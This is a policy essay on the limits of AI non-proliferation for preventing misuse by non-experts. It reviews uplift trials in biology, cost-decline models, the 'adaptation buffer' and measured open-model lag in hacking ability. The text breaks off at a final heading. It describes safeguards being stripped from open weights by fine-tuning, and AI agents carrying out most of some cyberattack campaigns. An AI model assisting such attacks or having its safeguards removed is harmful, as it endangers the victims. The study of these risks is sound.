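# Limits of non-proliferation for frontier AI, and other ways to manage misuse by non-experts

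## What non-proliferation of AI means and whom it is meant to stop

Non-proliferation is policy that tries to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to new actors. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means limiting atomic weapons to as few actors as possible. In AI policy, it mostly refers to governments using export controls to keep advanced computer chips from certain buyers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends the idea to trained models and the algorithms and data behind them. In its broad sense, the term covers controls on chips, on the files that hold a trained model, and on who may use the model and for what.

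The worry behind non-proliferation is that advanced AI could help people carry out attacks they lack the skill for. A biological attack or a cyberattack on a hospital has usually required training that few people have, and most of those people don't want to carry out such attacks. Several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because of this worry. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, the companies' tests had failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This result falls well short of showing that the models could provide such help.

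### Frontier, open-weight and closed models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model can lose that status within months when better ones appear, even though it is no less capable than before. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them can use and alter the model.

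Developers differ in how much access they give to their models. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that starts with models no outsider can use. Next are models that people can use through an app, then models that other companies' software can call. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. All of these are closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service the developer controls, if at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A few developers also publish the training data and code.

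For misuse, the step from closed to open-weight matters more than any other on this scale. The developer of a closed model can monitor for suspicious requests, refuse them, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. But open weights also let researchers without large budgets study and adapt models, and let clinics and law firms keep sensitive data on their own computers.

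A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would have the strongest system available, with no developer monitoring its use. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft, but they doubt that current data centres could keep out the best-resourced attackers.

### Non-experts, states and runaway systems

A non-expert, or "novice" in the language of trials, is a person without the specialist training that a harmful act would normally require. The term is relative to the act, so a professional programmer is a non-expert in virology. Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with AI over what the same person could achieve with other available tools. Textbooks and search engines already teach a good deal, so a model that only repeats what a beginner would soon have found online provides no uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

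UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) uses "non-state actor" for an individual or entity that does not act under the lawful authority of any state. The term covers more than terrorists, as the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* makes clear. It also does not depend on skill, so a trained virologist acting alone is both a non-state actor and an expert. Advocates of AI non-proliferation worry most about non-state actors who are not experts, because they far outnumber experts.

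Misuse by states is a different problem from misuse by non-experts. A government that wants a weapons programme can hire specialists, so a model that coaches beginners adds less to what it can already do. It also has territory and trade to lose, so other governments can threaten it or bargain with it. Controls that work on one kind of adversary may therefore do little against another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes this point about security features built into chips. These features need only make evasion cost more than compliance when the adversary is a company dodging a rule or a well-funded non-state group, but when it is a state with its own semiconductor laboratories, the most one can ask is that tampering leaves evidence. The paper does not include lone amateurs among its adversaries, presumably because they would never own data-centre hardware.

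The third danger is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This can arise without anyone intending harm, even in the most careful laboratory, so keeping a model away from criminals does not prevent it. Some measures help with both misuse and loss of control. For instance, limiting who can assemble large numbers of chips also limits who can build a system that might escape its operators' control.

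### The case for non-proliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a prominent version of the case for non-proliferation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, describes the strategy as a national-security framework with three components. The first is deterrence among the great powers, each of which could sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The strategy calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The second is American competitiveness. The third is non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors.

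The argument for non-proliferation has two premises. The first is that capable AI is dual-use: the knowledge that speeds up a vaccine project can also help someone planning an epidemic. The second is that some people want to cause mass harm and will not be deterred by the threats that restrain a superpower, since they have no data centres to sabotage and perhaps no wish to survive. Governments therefore have to limit what these people can do. Rival governments share that interest because terrorists threaten them all. Governments have also done something similar before, by controlling the fissile material for nuclear weapons and the precursors for chemical ones.

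Non-proliferation has three parts. Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them to rogue actors. States would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. This should block anyone who hopes to train or run a powerful model on their own hardware. Information security protects the weights of the most advanced models and should stop people from stealing a finished model to avoid the cost of training one. AI safeguards are technical measures that stop a model from helping with misuse, and they are meant to stop customers who have ordinary access to the model and ask it for such help.

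The scheme is attractive because each pillar covers a route that the others leave open. For non-experts, though, the safeguards matter most. Someone with no training in biology is unlikely to train a frontier model or break into the company that did, and will use whatever is available. Safeguards hold only while the model stays closed. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, other people can remove its safeguards, and guarding the closed model achieves very little. The case for non-proliferation therefore depends on dangerous capabilities remaining in closed models. That is hard to guarantee for long because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, which is one reason some critics would put society's resilience first.

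### How far the nuclear comparison carries

Governments have already begun to control AI chips somewhat as they control uranium. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who sees these rules as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". Four features made nuclear non-proliferation workable, and how well the model fits AI depends on how far AI shares them.

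Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, so whoever controls the material controls the weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) identifies the one important similarity to AI, which is that frontier models also depend on a finite physical input, advanced chips. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, accepts chips only as the closest thing AI has to plutonium, because better algorithms can partly substitute for better hardware. The commentary's argument is stronger for any policy that must last, because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, but nobody has found a minimum amount of computing power for a given AI ability.

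Civil and military uses of nuclear technology can also be separated. A power station can run on fuel far below bomb grade, so the United States can supply nuclear fuel to partner countries on condition that they do not enrich uranium themselves. AI has no such dividing line. Klyman and Piliero observe that a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist with a nerve agent, and that it has no separate "mode" for harmful uses that a supplier could leave out. Because AI has so many uses, a country that goes without advanced systems also gives up benefits in medicine, software, schooling and most other fields.

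The AI Frontiers commentary adds that having even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. This distinction holds for national power, but it holds less well for misuse by non-experts, which depends on whether a model is good enough to guide a novice through a particular harmful task. A model that can do this can still do it after falling far behind the frontier. In this respect it resembles an old nuclear weapon, though it is much easier to copy.

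Few suppliers make the key inputs, and in this respect chips closely resemble nuclear technology. The Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips; Ansari names Samsung and Intel as its only competitors as of 2023. TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and the American firm Nvidia dominates chip design. How long this will last is uncertain. Ansari cites one assessment that puts Chinese chip-making "generations behind" in key segments and another that finds domestic Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Models come from many more developers, mostly private firms with products to sell. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023, against two from governments.

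Non-proliferation also involves inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of the nuclear material in each state and checks them with seals, cameras and visits. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) outlines what an AI counterpart would have to verify: the computing power used in training, the type and size of the model, whether safety tests took place, and any limits on where and how the model may be used. Some of this looks feasible. Ansari quotes a study of arms-control verification by Baker, who expects that preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. But chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that could be detected at a border, and the tools for verifying AI are not ready. On-chip meters that count computations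 need between 18 months and four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough.

The IAEA inspects states, with their consent, so even a flawless inspectorate of that kind would miss a lone amateur. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that once a strong open model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce the model's guardrails or check what it is for. This overstates the problem a little. The authorities can no longer see the exchange between the user and the model, but a person planning an attack still has to buy materials or break into somebody's network, either of which can leave traces.

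The most fundamental difference from nuclear technology is that a finished model is a file. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. (The weights of frontier models can run to terabytes, which may make theft somewhat easier to spot.) Governments have tried to control software before, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the Wassenaar Arrangement as the closest precedent. This group of states, which coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list in 2013. Hatz, discussing proposals to govern chips, notes that nuclear history has no parallel to publishing a model's weights. The nuclear comparison therefore lends decent support to controls on who can build the next frontier model, but very little to the idea that a model already in circulation can be contained.

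### Where policy can act

Between the training of a model and the aftermath of an attack lie several places where policy can act. Non-proliferation works at the first three. The later ones belong largely to resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source, and they do not depend on knowing which model an attacker used. In order, they are:

1. Development: governments can control who obtains the chips for training, and developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data and guard the weights.
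2. Release: a developer can decide whether to publish the weights at all, and can first offer the model to small groups to see what goes wrong.
3. Access: the company behind a closed model can check who its customers are, reserve some abilities for those it has checked, and watch for misuse.
4. Physical or digital steps towards harm: makers of synthetic DNA can screen orders and buyers, and organisations can fix weak points in their networks before an intruder finds them.
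5. Response: health authorities can detect an outbreak early and trace contacts, while the operators of a hacked network can isolate the infected part and keep essential services running.
6. Recovery: stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and backups that sit offline, shorten the time before hospitals, firms and households are back on their feet.

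## How much AI helps people without expertise

All of these measures have drawbacks, which are easier to justify if AI helps non-experts a lot. Four kinds of evidence help show how much it does: question-and-answer tests, comparisons of novices with and without AI on written or computer tasks, laboratory trials, and records of real misuse. Their results often seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

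### How researchers measure uplift

In a question test, or benchmark, researchers give a model hard problems and compare its answers with those of human experts. They can cheaply rerun the test on every new model. For years, a low score also gave developers a reason to think a model was safe, since a model that knows less than an expert can hardly substitute for one. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that changed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score is harder to interpret because, although the model evidently has the knowledge, a beginner may not know what to ask for, notice a wrong answer or manage to act on a right one.

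To measure how much AI helps novices, researchers give one group AI and the internet, give another group the internet alone, and compare how they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for the difference, because the word presumes an improvement and the evidence does not always show one. In the cheaper version of these studies, novices answer questions at a computer or draft a plan that experts grade. The novices don't have to carry out the plan, so its grade is an expert's guess about what would happen if someone tried it.

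In a laboratory trial, the novices carry out real procedures with harmless stand-ins, and researchers measure what they produce to determine who succeeded. If the trial is randomised, the groups are unlikely to differ much in anything except access to the AI. But these trials are slow. METR estimates that the largest one so far cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

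Records of real misuse are the only direct evidence about people who are trying to do harm. These records come largely from companies that run closed models, so they leave out anyone who escaped notice or used an open-weight model. They also have no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same attacker would have managed without AI.

### Written and computer tasks

In an early experiment, the research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups' plans (described in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*).

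Two years later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got a different result in trials described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude Opus 4 and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence.

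Researchers from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran a broader comparison on biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 novices who worked on eight sets of questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. Those with AI could choose among several frontier models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

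AI slightly more than tripled the novices' accuracy, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 2.63 to 6.87.

Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the two groups scored about the same. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

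AI helped novices a great deal, but it did not turn them into experts. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices were not making full use of the help available. Novices with AI were also overconfident, which could waste weeks in a laboratory. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and Nemesys Insights, aimed to define in advance what would count as dangerous uplift. For three of the four kinds of weapon they studied (chemical, biological and radiological), participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a relevant degree. One group wrote attack plans with ordinary internet search, another used a model that Amazon had not yet released, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with its help. Experts graded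 the plans without knowing who had used AI.

The experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as a specialist teacher's. Yet the study confirmed material uplift (a statistically significant effect large enough to matter) only for radiological weapons. It is hard to say why Anthropic found a clear benefit in biology and Amazon did not, because the two companies tested different models and graded the plans differently.

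### Laboratory trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest laboratory trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, though half came from biological fields. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five harmless tasks that together approximate the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. They had a stocked laboratory but no instructor or written procedures. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

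The main measure, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. But because so few people in either group succeeded, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of its level without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that level.

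Participants completed the tasks much less often than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had forecast 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

People with AI did somewhat better on more detailed measures. On the core task that most people passed, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis done after the trial pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with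 a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore leaves open whether mid-2025 models helped at all, but makes a fivefold effect unlikely for users like these.

Smaller pilot studies add little precision. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology lab attempted a harmless three-day task. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, and with groups of five, a difference of two people means very little. Anthropic found no uplift in an eight-person pilot in 2024, in which even participants with only internet access did surprisingly well on basic procedures.

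### Why paper and bench results differ

Part of the explanation is who asks the questions. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and that an expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better follow-up, which a novice often can't do. At Los Alamos, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. That error is easy to catch, but a beginner would find it much harder to notice a mistake about which reagent to use.

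Laboratory work also relies on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like. Participants with AI had less confidence in it in the eighth week than in the second.

Modest help with each task can produce a sizeable relative gain in the chance of finishing them all, even if nearly everyone still fails. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, notes that the chance of finishing all the core tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each. Suppose that a novice has a 20% chance at each of three independent tasks, and that AI raises each chance to 25%. The chance of completing all three then nearly doubles, from 0.8% to about 1.6%,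 but a trial with 150 people would almost certainly miss the difference.

Bad advice also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND, based on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The reanalysis looked at one decision that participants could make entirely at a computer, the choice of materials for a later step. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered wrong items along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 went into their last attempt with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

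The success rate for the hands-on part therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The higher figure may be somewhat inflated, since people who chose their materials well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that the AI gave adequate help and participants failed because they lacked hands-on skill. A lack of skill would be a more lasting obstacle than bad advice, because models' advice can improve much faster than people can acquire years of practice.

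Some of that improvement has already happened. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made, and that they handle badly worded questions better. For most of the trial, the best models participants could use were from the generation of o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. By November 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra, so even the newest models in the trial are about 15 months behind today's. The trial is still the best evidence on what novices can do in the lab, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how much current models can help them. METR recommends running new trials every six months or so to keep up.

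### What developers concluded about their own models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. Anthropic and the other companies that added safeguards that year acted before anyone had shown that a novice could succeed, because the possible harm was so great.

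That order of events makes sense given how long trials take. METR notes that the filters companies now use against such requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waited for a laboratory trial to show large uplift would release a dangerous model before its filters were ready. The case for acting before trial results is weaker when safeguards block many legitimate scientists, because they continually hinder research while their benefit remains uncertain.

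In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, so this figure is weak evidence about the protections that Anthropic introduced with that model.

Assessments from 2026 have not settled how much AI helps people without expertise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, still describes the evidence from tests and benchmarks as ambiguous, and says the company introduced strong safeguards out of caution. Amazon's study confirmed no material uplift in biology, and informed the company's decisions about safeguards and release.

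OpenAI has recently tested how much scientific work AI models can do themselves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three tests, which measure whether the model can predict the outcome of unpublished experiments, whether it can invent new methods in computational biology, and how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out by itself on benign organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from the same month, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. These tests do not measure uplift, because no novice takes part. But a model that can plan the work, interpret the results and perhaps direct laboratory machines would leave less for an unskilled person to get wrong, and a trial of novices who type questions into a chatbot would then understate the danger.

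### Misuse on record

Real misuse is much better documented for cyberattacks than for biology. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in an assessment commissioned by governments that companies' own security analyses indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI to assist their operations. Anthropic made a much stronger claim in its September report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One heading reads "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

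The report's examples include a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several people seeking money, and an operator spying for a state. According to Anthropic, each sustained a campaign against many victims, which would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Some of the criminals appeared to belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

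These people's level of skill is less clear. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran a large automated operation to harvest credentials, which is not a typical beginner's project, but left some of the operation's own passwords and addresses exposed. AI may have let this person take on more than they had the skill to manage, or they may have been a careless professional. The cases are convincing evidence that one person with AI can do the work of a team, but weaker evidence that someone with no training can do the work of an expert. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical, so they can't be used to estimate how often novices try and fail.

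By contrast, the five biological cases the report describes all involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case it judged the help to be mainly clerical, partly because the researcher was using two of its weaker models. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat due to Claude.

This contrast is roughly what we would expect from the laboratory trials. An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself and find out within seconds whether a step worked. In biology, a person still has to obtain materials, handle them correctly and wait days for a result that may be hard to interpret.

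### Skill, materials and intent as barriers

People who doubt the danger from novices can point out that about 94% of the participants in Active Site's trial failed, with or without AI. A real attempt would be harder still, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants worked only four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study at home or ask another person for help, and a determined attacker would not have these limits.

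Jia, Bostock and Mak (SecureBio, 2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that defenders rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. In their view, "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn to handle basic equipment within days or weeks, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, compete each year to engineer biological systems. Most of those students had teachers, though, so their success is only weak evidence about what a person could learn alone.

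In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people with only the internet passed a task that the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But very few passed all three core tasks, which supports the sceptics on everything beyond the basics. People seem to struggle less with dexterity than with making a long series of correct decisions and working out what went wrong. That is worrying in one respect, because better advice could help with those decisions and with troubleshooting.

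The first people to gain a dangerous amount from AI may not be complete beginners, because someone with a year or two of training can already recognise a bad answer and ask more precise questions. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials of more expert users now, but experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

AI helps less with getting materials. A model can't supply a laboratory, and makers of synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order. But Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised kits and easily available equipment have already made materials less of an obstacle. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that biological threats, unlike nuclear ones, start from things that are abundant in nature, so safety has depended more on people lacking the skill to use them. If so, a given amount of uplift matters more for biological weapons than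 for nuclear ones.

Intent is probably the strongest barrier, since few people want to cause mass deaths, and uplift trials leave it out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* tries to consider the barriers together. Its forecasters estimated that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expect other obstacles to prevent much of the effect, though even a doubling would be serious for an event that could kill millions. These estimates are judgements, and most of the forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the original trial.

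## Why a dangerous capability spreads, and how long the delay lasts

The safeguards on a closed model keep a dangerous capability from non-experts only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. How long that takes determines how much non-proliferation can achieve and how much time there is to prepare defences.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why the delay is limited. She considers *Superintelligence Strategy* an unusually clear statement of the view she opposes, and she accepts most of its premises. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep dangerous models away from most people indefinitely.

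Her argument starts from two opposing cost trends. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive. But once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, because researchers find methods that need less computation and new chips do more computation per dollar. A policy can therefore have a frontier target, meaning whichever models are best at the time, or a fixed-capability target, meaning a set level of ability, such as enough to guide a novice through a given attack.

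Limiting who can train frontier models is more manageable than keeping a fixed capability from spreading. A frontier training run may need hundreds of thousands of leading chips, which few organisations can buy and nobody can easily hide, so export controls can plausibly reduce the number of competitors. Containing a fixed capability gets harder every year. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She says export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement.

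Misuse by non-experts is a fixed-capability problem. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Containing a fixed AI capability forever would likewise mean monitoring a few data centres at first, and eventually every well-equipped office and bedroom.

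Some people argue that the frontier still matters most, because defenders with the newest models can always beat attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this argument holds in some cases and to some extent. A newer model might well help design a vaccine against a virus that somebody engineered with an older one. But a factory still has to make the vaccine, just as a hospital still has to install a software fix that a better model wrote, and both steps take longer than the model's work.

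### How quickly the price falls

A simple formula gives a feel for the pace. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs *C* when the ability first appears, and that the cost falls by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*f*^*t*. An organisation with a budget *B* can afford it once that figure has dropped to *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*f*) years.

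If a model first costs $100 million and costs fall threefold each year, an organisation with $1 million to spend has to wait about 4.2 years to afford it. If costs fall tenfold each year, it waits two years. An organisation with only $100,000 waits 6.3 years in the slower case and three in the faster one. These rates are illustrative, and the real rate surely differs between periods and capabilities.

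Measures that make AI more expensive delay its spread less than one might expect, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the cost increase. If a government doubled the cost of training for everyone outside a trusted group, it would delay them by ln(2)/ln(*f*) years, or about seven and a half months at *f* = 3 and less than four months at *f* = 10. Each doubling would cause that delay only once, so to keep a capability permanently out of reach of a given budget, the government would have to keep raising the cost as fast as technical progress lowered it.

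The formula accounts only for money. A buyer with a million dollars still needs engineers and training data, so most will wait longer than the formula predicts. But the formula can greatly overestimate the delay for non-experts who want to misuse AI, because they don't need to train a model. They can wait until a capable organisation publishes its weights, and then pay only to run the model. The falling cost of training matters to them mainly because it increases the number of organisations, in any country, that could publish such a model. One open release can therefore reduce the delay from the several years the formula predicts to a few months.

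### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes using the delay to build defences, rather than trying to prevent proliferation indefinitely. She calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it, for example by making networks more secure or improving the screening of DNA orders. Many of these defences involve no AI.

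The buffer may be too short to put a defence in place. Suppose a defence takes 18 months to put in place, and work on it begins when the capability appears at the frontier. If an equally capable open model follows four to seven months later, as British government testers estimated in July 2026 for hacking ability, attackers will have the capability for 11 to 14 months before the defence is complete. This calculation is simplified, because a half-finished defence already protects some people and attackers need time to learn what a new model can do for them.

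Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to restrict a new capability briefly. She approves of the usual pattern, in which developers keep their strongest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later, and is happy for others to call that non-proliferation. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities so that work on defences can start sooner. Six months' warning shortens exposure as much as six months' restriction does, without limiting legitimate users. In the example above, 11 to 14 months of warning would eliminate the exposure.

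In 2025 Toner believed that the buffer had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Active Site's trial that summer found no clear effect, although its results were too imprecise to rule one out. Even if Toner's forecast was premature, that wouldn't make her wrong to want work to begin. The decision to start an 18-month project before the danger arrives has to be based on a forecast, and some forecasts will be premature.

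Toner describes several ways her approach could fail. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict, in which case she thinks society's chances would be poor. New techniques might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Operators of critical infrastructure might find it extremely hard to change their practices. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than people.

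Toner's disagreement with supporters of non-proliferation may be narrower than it looks. When she presses them, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, protect American models from theft, and give defenders a head start, which is close to what she wants. They still disagree about whether governments should try to hold back a given capability permanently. The value of a shorter delay depends on how far open models are behind closed ones, which researchers have begun to measure.

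### The measured lag in hacking ability

To estimate the lag, testers give the same tasks to open and closed models, find the earliest closed model that does about as well as a new open one, and count the months between their releases. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the open-weight model most capable at hacking.

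AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest could be done by a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would be difficult for someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

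On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had found for open models released between January and September 2025.

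The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far than the Claude models. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. That is a fall of about 45-fold in five months, far faster than either rate in the example above, but it measures the price of using a model, which depends on the seller's margin as well as on technical progress.

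AISI's estimate has several limits. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The comparison reached back only to closed models from February 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Nobody could tell in July whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

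### Kimi K3

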